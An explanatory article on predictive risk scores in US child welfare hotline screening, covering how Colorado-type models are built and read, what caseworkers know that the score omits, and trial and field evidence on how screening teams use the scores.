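# Human judgement and automated decision tools in child welfare casework

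## What do child welfare workers decide, and what does a risk score add?

Child welfare agencies are public bodies that receive reports of child abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, arrange help for families and, in the most serious cases, remove children from their homes. In the United States, states and counties run these agencies, often under the name Child Protective Services. Grimon and Mills (2026) write in *Better Together?* that the agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. They also cite an estimate that 37% of American children go through an investigation before adulthood. Agencies do not have the staff to visit every reported family.

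Over the past decade, some child welfare agencies have given staff a predictive risk model to help them sort cases. The model uses administrative records to estimate the likelihood of a future event, usually the child's removal from home into foster care. Staff see the result as a risk score, most often a number from 1 to 20. Agencies that use these scores generally leave the decision to their staff, so they have to work out how worker and tool can together produce better decisions than either would alone. Researchers call that result complementarity. Most of the evidence on it comes from a few US counties, including Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, and another large Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills do not name, where they ran a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022.

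### From a phone call to a decision

In an invented case, set in a county like the one in the trial, a teacher calls the child abuse hotline on a Monday afternoon. A nine-year-old girl has told her that she looks after her seven-year-old brother most nights while their mother is out, and that there is often no dinner. The teacher has to call because school employees, like police officers and medical staff, are mandated reporters, whom the law requires to report a suspicion at once. The agency calls a report like this one a referral, and a single referral may name several children. Mandated reporters make three quarters of the referrals in the trial county.

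The hotline worker writes down the allegation. Colorado's rules then give the county 24 hours to search the state's case management system and its own files for earlier referrals, the actions that followed and any services the family received, according to a federal summary, Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). Staff also gather what they can from schools, doctors and police. In the invented case, the search turns up two earlier referrals for neglect, one closed without a visit and one investigated without a clear finding.

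On Tuesday morning the referral goes to a screening team, which Colorado calls a RED Team (for "review, evaluate, direct"). Screening staff have minutes for each referral. According to *RED Team*, an explanatory sheet on the procedure, a team has three to five staff, including at least one supervisor, and one person reads the referral aloud while another takes notes. The team decides what abuse or neglect the caller alleges, whether it meets the criteria for an agency response, and how fast that response should come. The trial county ran three or four teams every weekday, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. One member looked up the family's records while another typed the main points into a shared document, and the team talked until everyone agreed.

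The team can screen the referral in, which sends a caseworker to the family, or screen it out. Colorado law requires the county to screen in a referral that contains a specific allegation of abuse or neglect as the law defines it, gives enough information to find the child, and concerns someone under 18. The last two conditions are easy to apply, but the first leaves a good deal of room for judgement, since a mother's absence in the evening may or may not amount to neglect. Practice varies as a result. The trial county screened in about 30% of referrals, against a national average of 50%. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that Douglas County, under the same state rules, had historically screened in 60% to 70%. Some of that gap must come from differences in who gets reported and for what, but probably not all of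 it.

A family that the team screens out may get a voluntary visit or an offer of services. Otherwise it hears nothing, and often never learns that anyone called.

Suppose the team screens the two children in. It also sets the response time, which is immediate if there may be present danger of moderate to severe harm, within three days if such danger is impending, and within five if the referral raises no safety concern. The team chooses three days, and one caseworker, the investigator, then takes over most of the work. The investigator must interview or observe the children, tell the mother what the allegations are, and give her a chance to respond. A safety assessment form is due for approval within 14 days of the first contact with the child, and the whole assessment within 60 days of the referral. The assessment usually ends in one of three findings. "Founded" means that the evidence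 makes abuse or neglect more likely than not, "unfounded" means that there is clear evidence it did not happen, and "inconclusive" covers the cases in between. Some counties can also place a lower-risk family on a voluntary track that involves no finding.

The investigator also decides whether to recommend voluntary or mandatory services or, in extreme situations, removal, which involves a court. The investigator in this example might find a mother who works night shifts and has no childcare, and arrange some. That would be a more common outcome than foster care, as the county removed 2% of the children in the sample during the trial.

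The risk score was used only at the team meeting. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool and read out each child's score. Investigators did not have access to the scores. Douglas County considered giving them access, because an investigator sent out because of a high score might not understand why an innocuous allegation had led to a visit. It decided against this out of concern that the score would interfere with clinical judgement. The score also came too late to help when a child there was in immediate danger, because the state system matched new referrals to old records overnight and staff could not see a score until the next day.

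### Judgement, checklists and models

Without any tool, a screening team reads the allegation and the history and weighs them based on experience. The team can take anything into account, but two teams may weigh the same facts differently, and a long record takes time to read. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Erin Dalton says of intuition, "The gut isn't just that good at this." Dalton directs the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an early user of predictive models.

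Checklists were the first remedy, and agencies began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s. The best known are those of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms for different stages of a case. On a risk form, the worker answers fixed questions about the child and the parents, each answer carries a set number of points, and the total puts the family in a risk class. The points often come from statistics on past cases, and a form built this way is already a statistical model, with the caseworker supplying the data by hand. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020), which covers 50 publications on computational tools in US child welfare, traces these "actuarial" forms to the state data systems that the federal government began to fund in 1995.

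A predictive risk model replaces the form with data already in the case management system, so workers don't have to answer questions and can't adjust their answers to reach the total they had in mind. Los Angeles County was considering both approaches in September 2016, when its board asked for a report on them. Nash (2017) reported back the following May in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*.

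In March 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US health department that funds and oversees state child welfare programmes, backed predictive models over the manual forms. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) describes the forms as slow to complete, open to human error and influence, and of minimal predictive accuracy, and the models as more accurate, more consistent and far less work. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) cautions that bias can enter through either kind of tool.

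Forms and models are also hard to rank because they use different information. An investigator who fills in a form after a home visit records what she saw that week, while a model run at the screening stage has only old records, because nobody has visited yet. Comparing their accuracy is meaningful only if both predict the same event at the same stage of the case. Agencies often keep both. In the Colorado trial county, investigators went on completing their risk and safety forms, and other people used the score for an earlier decision.

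### How a score of the Colorado type comes about

The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, developed the tools in both Douglas County and the trial county. Its method is fairly conventional, and for the trial county it was roughly as follows.

The developers began with about 500,000 "child-referrals" from across Colorado between 2010 and 2014. A child-referral is one child on one referral, so the invented phone call would add two rows, and a child reported four times would appear in four rows.

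The developers then labelled each row with whether the agency had removed the child from home within two years of the referral. This is the target outcome, the recorded event that the model learns to predict as a stand-in for the harm the agency cares about. For Douglas County, the developers tried four candidate outcomes before settling on removal. Grimon and Mills explain the choice by saying that removal, though partly discretionary, is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. But because removal is also the agency's own action, it is an imperfect measure of harm.

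The model bases its predictions on several hundred features, which are facts about each child and household. They cover demographics (excluding race, ethnicity and disability), the household members' past dealings with child welfare, and some data from other social services. Past dealings with child welfare provide most of the predictive power. The features do not include the current allegation, because the text of incoming referrals does not reach the state servers on which the model runs. For the two invented children, the model would use the earlier neglect referrals but not the teacher's call.

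The developers fitted these data with a logistic regression. Each feature x gets a weight b, and the model adds up the products:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

It then turns the sum into a probability of removal between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of −5.3 gives a probability of about 0.5%, a sum of −1.8 gives 14%, and a sum of −0.08 gives 48%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the actual removals and non-removals as probable as possible. With several hundred features, the model could fit chance patterns in the old data, so the developers used a variant called LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. A feature that does not improve the fit enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The team considered two more flexible methods, random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees,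 but chose the regression because it runs faster. Under an agreement with the county, the full list of candidate features is public, but the list of features the model kept is not.

In the last step, the developers rank children by their predicted probability of removal and divide the ranking into 20 bands of equal size. A score of 1 marks the 5% of children least likely to be removed, and a score of 20 marks the 5% most likely. When a new referral arrives, the tool scores each child and displays the household's highest score most prominently.

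### Reading the number

The usual measure of how well such a model ranks children is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If one child is picked at random from those the agency removed within two years and another from those it did not, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the first child the higher probability. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The Colorado model's AUC is 0.76, so it puts about three pairs in four in the right order. The AUC for Allegheny County's tool was 0.72. Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to the much larger body of data behind the Colorado model, although that model had fewer kinds of record to draw on.

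An AUC of 0.76 means that the model ranks 76% of pairs of children correctly, not that 76% of its predictions are right or that a team following it would make the right decision 76% of the time. Many of these pairs are easy to rank, such as a child whose family has ten earlier referrals and a child whose family has none, but the cases a screening team finds hard differ much less. The AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would leave it at 0.76 but make every percentage on the screen wrong.

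In the trial county, the predicted chance of removal within two years was below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. If the invented siblings both scored 15, which sounds high on a scale that ends at 20, they would belong to a group in which about 14 of every 100 children were predicted to enter foster care within two years and 86 were not. Even at a score of 20, slightly more than half would be predicted to stay at home. The probability rises unevenly, by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15 and by another 34 between 15 and 20. The tool showed the probability in a corner of the screen and workers knew that the scale was uneven, yet in their meetings they seem to have talked only about the score. The bands rank children against others in the data behind a particular model, so a 20 in a county with fewer removals can stand for a considerably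 lower probability.

Grimon and Mills used state hospital records, which the developers had never had, to test whether high scores go with harm or only with removal. Among control-group children, whose scores the screening teams could not see, higher scores went with more hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment. The pattern held across the main racial, sex and income groups. This is decent evidence that the score carries information about children's safety on average across large groups, but it leaves a great deal uncertain about any particular child.

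The score adds little new information, since workers could already look up nearly everything that goes into it, but it may still be useful. The model summarizes a family's history in one number, using the same weights every time, for a meeting where nobody has an hour to read the file. In the trial, 29% of children came from families with no history with the agency, so the model had much less information to summarize for them.

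Douglas County commissioned work on such a tool in early 2017, when its population and referrals were growing and it had invested in linking its welfare and child welfare data. In the feasibility study that followed, Vaithianathan and colleagues scored past referrals. Staff had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest. Some of these decisions may well have been mistakes, but staff had information about the allegation that the model lacked, and the legal grounds for investigating depend on the allegation. Trainers in the trial county gave two examples. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse will probably score low, but state law requires an investigation. The team should not investigate if what the caller describes is not abuse or neglect in law, even though a child with a long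 history will probably score high.

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

Predictive models remain uncommon in American child welfare. Twenty-one state and local agencies attended an ACF round table on them in December 2025, and StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using one. Idaho was then planning a statewide launch for early 2026. Allegheny County's tool, in use since 2016, has drawn the most scrutiny. The Associated Press raised questions about bias and transparency in 2022, and the Justice Department was reportedly looking into the tool the next year. The county maintained that the tool had reduced racial disparities in screening.

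In November 2025, however, a federal executive order told ACF to expand states' use of such technology. The issue brief followed in March, and on 28 May ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the funding notice, provided for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, each covering three years, and limited them to state, territorial and tribal agencies. The permitted uses go beyond hotline screening to include flagging high-risk cases during investigations, balancing caseloads, and recruiting foster parents and matching them with children. Applicants had to explain how they would recalibrate their model over time and how they would set risk thresholds, including "opportunities for clinical overrides", which allow staff to depart from what the tool indicates.

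ACF received 21 applications. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. States may eventually receive more through a separate ACF reimbursement, which covers half of certain technology costs, has no fixed limit and is open to any state without a grant. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, Alex Adams, who heads ACF, says that all the funded projects "focus on decision support, not decision making".

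Nebraska's plan is among the more ambitious. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a platform called TRACK, which the state intends to build and maintain without an outside vendor. TRACK is meant to help staff prioritise cases, spot chances to intervene earlier and move children into permanent homes sooner. Indiana has so far announced little beyond the general terms of the grant. Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) commits the state to developing models on local data, training staff to use them and evaluating the outcomes, over a three-year pilot starting on 30 September 2026.

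## What do caseworkers know that the score leaves out?

The Colorado model uses only old records, so in the invented case it would give the two siblings the same scores whether the teacher had called about missed dinners, a broken arm or untidy homework. The screening team also knows what the teacher said in the call, including what she saw and how she learned of it.

The team must also apply the law, and the legal test for an investigation depends on the allegation, so it can support the opposite decision from the score. This possible conflict is one reason Grimon and Mills could not include in their trial a group of families whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone.

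Staff may also know who is actually around the child. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from the hotline in Allegheny County. One child had a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father linked to the referral in the records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. Another child had a low score, but the caller gave worrying details about a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff screened the referral in. Both decisions look sensible, although the paper reports no later outcome for either child.

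Some of what a screener knows does affect the score. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's own research brief, reports that before running the tool, screeners check the caller's account against official data and add other relevant people in the household. Their choice of whom to add can change the result. One screener described a mother with no history of her own whose referral became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, who had children elsewhere with long records. The tool does not account for each adult's relationship to the child, so a father who has not seen his son for twelve years may raise the score as much as one who lives with him.

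### Danger and benefit

A worker deciding whether to investigate has to judge both how much danger the child is in and how much an investigation would reduce it. If p₀ is the chance of serious harm when the agency doesn't investigate and p₁ is the chance when it does, the danger is p₀ and the benefit of investigating is p₀ − p₁. In this invented example, a team has four referrals and enough staff to investigate two.

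| Family | What the team knows | p₀ | p₁ | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long history; a caseworker already visits every week | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| B | Investigated four months ago; the caller repeats the old allegation | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| C | No history; a violent new partner has just moved in | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| D | One old referral; the mother has lost her childcare | 8% | 3% | 5 points |

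The team should investigate A and B if it ranks families by danger, but C and D if it ranks them by how much an investigation would reduce the danger. Across 100 such sets of four families, serious harm would occur in 70 families if the team investigated none of them, in 65 if it investigated A and B, and in 57 if it investigated C and D. The two rankings would agree if an investigation removed the same fraction of the danger in every family. They differ when the agency has already done most of what it can for the families in the greatest danger.

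This seems to happen in practice. In the trial county, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. Among families whose scores the teams could not see, teams screened in about the same share at every score. Grimon and Mills attribute this mostly to the current allegation, which often matters more than history, but they also think another visit may add little for a family the agency already knows well. That reading is reasonable, though nobody asked the teams to estimate the benefit of a visit.

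The score is also an imperfect guide to p₀, because it predicts removal under the agency's past practice, when the agency investigated some families and not others. Investigations can also be intrusive and traumatic, so a gain of two points for family A might not justify another investigation.

### How Allegheny's hotline staff use what they know

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny hotline office, on two visits within two weeks. Nine call screeners and four supervisors took part. The researchers watched screeners handle 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked staff to think aloud while working, interviewed all 13, and sorted the notes and transcripts into themes. This kind of study is good at showing how people reason and what frustrates them, but not how often they are right.

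Screeners put a lot of effort into working out why a record looked the way it did. Repeated referrals raise the Allegheny score, but a screener who had spoken to the people involved sometimes concluded that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, or that a caller had misunderstood another culture. One screener disregarded a parent's old criminal record after seeing a clean decade and signs of a new life. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) likewise says that prison ten years ago has "nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular parent, but across thousands of families an old conviction might still help predict risk, in which case a screener who always ignored it would sometimes be wrong.

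How much staff relied on the score also depended on what they believed about it, and much of that was guesswork. Their training had covered little more than how to run the tool, and the screen showed only a number or a message that the referral was a mandatory screen-in or screen-out. The county had withheld details because it feared staff would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Screeners began betting on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see the difference. They learned a fair amount this way, but some of it was wrong. Many thought that more people on a referral meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but more children lower it, other things being equal. One screener told the researchers that the current allegation made no difference, then watched a score rise after adding allegations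 of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse.

Some staff followed high scores against their own judgement because they knew an analytics team tracked overrides. Staff did not always report the score's influence on them reliably. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but was then seen changing one from screen-out to screen-in because the score was high.

Staff also focused on whether the child was safe now, whereas the score estimated risk over the next two years. The county intended the score to complement staff's shorter-term judgement, but *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), from the same research group, reports that workers were unsure how to combine the two. Some objected to using long-term risk as a reason to investigate at all. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, because only the agency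 can remove a child.

Even so, all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were undecided. One screener found it helpful with reports of a dirty house, where it was hard to tell a real risk from a personal dislike of mess. Scores between about 10 and 14 were the least useful, and staff generally disregarded them.

In line with these complaints, staff asked to see the main factors behind a score and how much each person on the referral contributed to it. Several wanted to remove a factor and see how the score changed, which would replace their improvised experiments, and some wanted help explaining a decision to the caseworker who would have to act on it. Kawakami and colleagues also recommend training on where the tool is likely to fail and a way for workers to add what they know about a case to the score. The staff requests came from 13 people in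 one office, and the study did not test whether any of the changes would improve decisions.

### What reaches the written record

A worker's knowledge could help a model if it were in the data, and agencies already ask workers to write a lot down. Washington State's experience suggests that how they record it matters. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a checklist that more than 30 states have adopted. Washington investigators filled in the checklist and also wrote a narrative of each case. An earlier project had coded the narratives of 2,000 cases as numbers, which allowed a factor-by-factor comparison with the checklist.

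The middle column below shows how often the checklist recorded no risk when the narrative described one. The last column shows how often the checklist recorded a moderate or high risk when the narrative stated that there was none.

| Risk factor | In the narrative, missing from the checklist | On the checklist, absent from the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
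| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

These figures do not measure the checklist's accuracy, because the same caseworker produced both accounts and either could be wrong. Sometimes both are right, as when an investigator finds that sexual abuse took place, which means a high rating on the checklist, but writes in the narrative that the child's main caregiver has since acted to protect the child, so no danger remains. A model trained only on the checklist would lack the information about the caregiver's actions.

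The checklist is also less objective than its numbers make it seem. Of the items used to predict the overall risk recorded for the child, the parent's "cooperation with agency" had the strongest association. Each step towards a worse rating multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk by about 1.5. A parent who strongly dislikes the caseworker may therefore be rated as more dangerous. Poor cooperation may be a real warning sign in some families, but the rating comes from one worker's impression, and a model built on it would reproduce that impression without the reasons behind it.

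Case notes record more of the reasons behind events than a score does. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, analysed 9,719 notes on 310 families at a Midwestern agency. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, and checked their reading of the results with caseworkers. Many of the 17 topics concerned work that a risk form barely covers, such as finding housing, getting a birth parent's consent for medical care, and arranging travel to supervised visits. Such details can change what a fact means. For example, a missed visit counts less against a mother if the notes show she had no way to get there.

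A follow-up study, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023), covered 12,391 notes on 462 families. Among the families with the most contact, discussion of risks, economic problems and legal procedure rose and fell over the life of a case. The researchers conclude that an estimate made at one moment cannot give a full picture of a family. Their evidence is indirect, because they used a topic model, which measures what workers write about, and this may differ from how much danger there is.

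The notes contain clearer examples, including some in which the agency added to a family's difficulties. One couple missed supervised visits with their son while they looked for stable housing, which they thought the judge would require. In another case, a parent told the caseworker about a rodent infestation that the landlord was slow to deal with. The caseworker rang the landlord, but then did a home safety assessment, which put the infestation on the family's permanent record as a risk.

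All of these families were already receiving services after an investigation. Hotline screeners deal with most families much earlier and know far less about them, so the notes are better evidence of the value of a caseworker's knowledge later in a case than at screening.

### Where judgement falls short

Extra information does not guarantee better decisions, and there is a serious case against relying on caseworkers' unaided judgement. One reason is that workers differ from one another. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that senior call screeners in Allegheny persistently screened in referrals at higher rates. Unless they were getting more serious calls, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on which screener took the call.

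Judgement can also be biased. In the Colorado trial, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. But family history, which is most of what the score measures, does not easily explain the gap. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) find that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both screening and removal. This suggests that earlier decisions contained some disparity that a score could help correct.

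Unaided teams also missed children whose records showed signs of risk. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams without the tool had screened out. These children later averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. Staff could have looked up nearly everything behind those scores, but the volume of data makes this difficult. Allegheny's administrative data contain hundreds of elements, which are hard to use systematically for each call, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The county meant its tool to help most when the call itself revealed too little.

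Wider research on prediction has found similar results. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, and the formulas have usually done at least as well, in part because they weigh the same facts in the same way every time. But these studies compare how well each predicts a specified outcome. Kawakami and colleagues warn that judging hotline staff by how well they predict removal may test them on a task they are not performing. A model could easily predict which children will enter foster care better than a team does and still select families A and B.

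### How much should the tool know?

One response is to give the model more of what the worker knows. Allegheny has partly done this. Its tool already drew on criminal and behavioural health records, and in 2018, at staff request, the county added broad categories for the type of allegation, such as neglect or caregiver substance abuse. These categories still leave out most of what a caller says. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2021) explores another approach, in which the model learns from patterns in workers' own decisions.

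The Colorado county kept its tool narrow partly for practical reasons, but Grimon and Mills also describe this as an intentional choice. They argue that staff will use a score more sensibly if they have important information that the tool lacks, and are aware that it lacks it. Leaving out the allegation also reminds staff that their own work still matters. At the end of the trial, supervisors could correctly say that the tool only summarised history.

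A clear boundary between what the score covers and what the worker adds also helps prevent the same evidence from being counted twice. Suppose that a score corresponds to a 14% chance of removal and that, among families with similar records, the current kind of allegation is three times as common where removal follows as where it does not. The odds of removal are 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16, and multiplying by three gives 0.49, a probability of 33%. If the model had already taken the allegation into account, the score would have corresponded to 33%, and a worker who did not realise this might adjust for the allegation again and arrive at 59%. Nobody on a screening team does this sum, but workers do adjust up or down from a score in light of what the caller said, and in Allegheny they disagreed about whether the score already included it.

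The evidence for narrow inputs is weaker than the argument for them. Outcomes improved in the Colorado trial, where the tool was narrow and staff knew what went into it, but nobody tested a broader version, which might have worked as well if staff had understood its inputs too. Grimon and Mills also calculate that, if investigations were highly effective, teams with the tool would do worse than a rule that picked out in advance the 30% of children who would later come to the most harm. No real tool could do that, but the gap suggests there may be room for improvement, and richer data is one way to look for it.

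More data does not always help, however. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained 14 models to predict which of 277 families at a Midwestern agency would be reunited with their children, using standard risk assessments, case notes or both. The best model using only assessment scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified just 16.7% of the families who were not reunited. The best model using only case notes identified 35.7% of them, while guessing "not reunited" for a random half of all families would have identified about 50%. The models did badly on this group partly because most families were reunited, so a model could score well overall by nearly always predicting reunion.

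This was a small and rather crude test of case notes. Moon and colleagues reduced each family's notes to the proportions of 19 topics, which discards most of what a caseworker wrote, and a better method might get more out of them. They mention earlier work in which adding text to administrative data may have reduced racial disparities in predictions of foster care placement. They still recommend using notes to understand cases and how the system treats families, rather than to build another risk score.

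There is also a practical reason for caution, which is that caseworkers learn much of what they know from what parents tell them. A parent who expects a remark about rodents to be used in a risk score has good reason not to mention them.

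## How do workers use a score in practice?

Observations at the Allegheny hotline showed that what staff say about a score is an unreliable guide to how they use it. Recordings of real meetings avoid this problem, and Douglas County allowed some to be made. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of the county's screening meetings, in which teams discussed 207 referrals.

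The meetings took place soon after the county introduced its tool, as part of a larger trial in which the county randomly chose which teams could see the score. All staff had three hours of training. They learned that the score was based on child welfare and benefits records, did not take the current referral into account and did not oblige them to do anything. Teams went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Those with access to the score opened it only after forming an initial view, and then made a final decision. A referral took 12 minutes on average, including about three for the history, four and a half for the report and just under three for the initial discussion.

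### When a Douglas County team opened the score

If the score matched the team's view, someone remarked that it made sense and the team moved on. The researchers saw nobody question a score that matched the team's view, though such scores can also mislead. A team that already wants to screen out a child with no records may treat the child's low score as support, even though the score was based on little data.

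Middling scores frustrated staff. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, so an 8 was a prediction that a child was unlikely to enter foster care. But one team, unsure about a complicated referral, took an 8 to reflect their own uncertainty, seemingly because it falls near the middle of a scale that ends at 20. The screen also had a chart of the removal rate at each score, but staff discussed only the score, as they did in the trial county.

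When staff disagreed with the score, they usually looked for what was wrong with it. Some objected to its reliance on history. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Others suspected the model gave too much weight to a particular fact, such as past drinking by parents who had been sober for two weeks. Staff also pointed to information the model could not access. They thought one score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. In four cases, they justified screening out by noting that the family was already seeing social workers or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

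Many of these objections were reasonable, since the model had no information about the current allegation or much of the family's present situation. Others were guesses about how the model worked. Staff often assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the Douglas County model did not use them. One worker attributed a low score to a history that contained only a drink-driving charge. The larger problem is that teams looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, which means a team will nearly always keep its first view, whether or not that view is right.

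Some teams made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, but the score was 15. The worker asked whether the family had much history, was told it did not, and said they would stick with 8.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one member argued that the child's cuts might not come from scratching, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a worker felt uncomfortable with the decision. The team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed investigating the two together. The researchers report no case in which a low score led a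 team to drop a planned investigation.

Only some of the 207 referrals came with a visible score, so the rate at which teams changed their minds was higher than two in 207, but it was clearly low. A change of mind was fairly easy to spot in a transcript because the teams had already stated a view.

The researchers' statistical test is less informative than the transcripts. They fitted a logistic regression of the screening decision on the score and got a coefficient of −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point on the score therefore went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. But the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so a referral scoring ten points higher than another could have anything from roughly 60% lower to 80% higher odds of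 an investigation.

These were early meetings in one county, and staff knew that researchers were watching. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams began meeting online during the pandemic. Even so, the staff showed no hostility to the tool in principle. They opened it as instructed and mostly found no reason in it to change their minds.

A newer trial suggests that high scores can also affect decisions later in a case. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examined 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which investigations needed closer attention. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others.

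### Newer staff and the score

Allegheny's hotline has enough data to show whether experience makes a difference. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* covers 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. The 11 senior screeners each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. The 16 junior screeners started after the tool arrived and each handled at least 300 referrals. The other 49 were temporary staff, who handled a quarter of the referrals.

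The study compares referrals with similar allegations, ages and family sizes, received in the same month and under the same supervisor. Each extra point on the score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior staff and 1.1 for junior staff. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance therefore rose by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a junior one. Senior staff screened in a larger share of referrals, but the gap narrowed from about 8 percentage points at a score of 5 to about 4 at a score of 20.

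Junior staff may have relied more on the score because they had never done the job without it, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 is small, and its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points. Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did, so inexperience alone can't be the reason. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex referrals to experienced screeners, which could account for some of the gap. The study measures only how closely decisions followed the score, so it doesn't show which group made better decisions.

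Scores and decisions were much more clearly related in Allegheny than in the Douglas County transcripts, partly because the Allegheny sample was far larger. Another reason is that Allegheny required referrals with a removal score of 18 or more to be screened in unless a supervisor overrode the requirement.

Turnover in this field is high, so if the difference between junior and senior staff is real, an agency's decisions will move closer to the score as senior screeners leave, even if the tool and policy don't change. An evaluator might mistake this change in staff for growing trust in the tool. The agency would also gradually lose the people who had learned to judge referrals without a score, and with them some of the independent judgement that is supposed to complement the model. The study recommends training that preserves this knowledge. For example, new screeners could work through past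 referrals with the score hidden before they use it on live ones.

### Scores in the morning only

A county in the western United States launched a similar tool on 16 December 2021. Because of a technical limit in its case management system, teams could see scores in their morning meetings but not in the afternoon. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study the tool's effects. Its data include 129,479 child-referral records from October 2020 to September 2023, but its main analyses use only 6,845 or about 22,800 of them.

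Morning and afternoon teams can't simply be compared, because the reports that come in overnight may differ from those that come in during the day. The usual solution is a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (morning after − afternoon after) − (morning before − afternoon before)

Suppose that morning teams screened in 45% of referrals before the launch and afternoon teams 40%, and that the figures afterwards were 43% and 41%. The gap shrank from five points to two, so the estimated effect is a reduction of three points. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any difference between mornings and afternoons that existed before anyone had a score.

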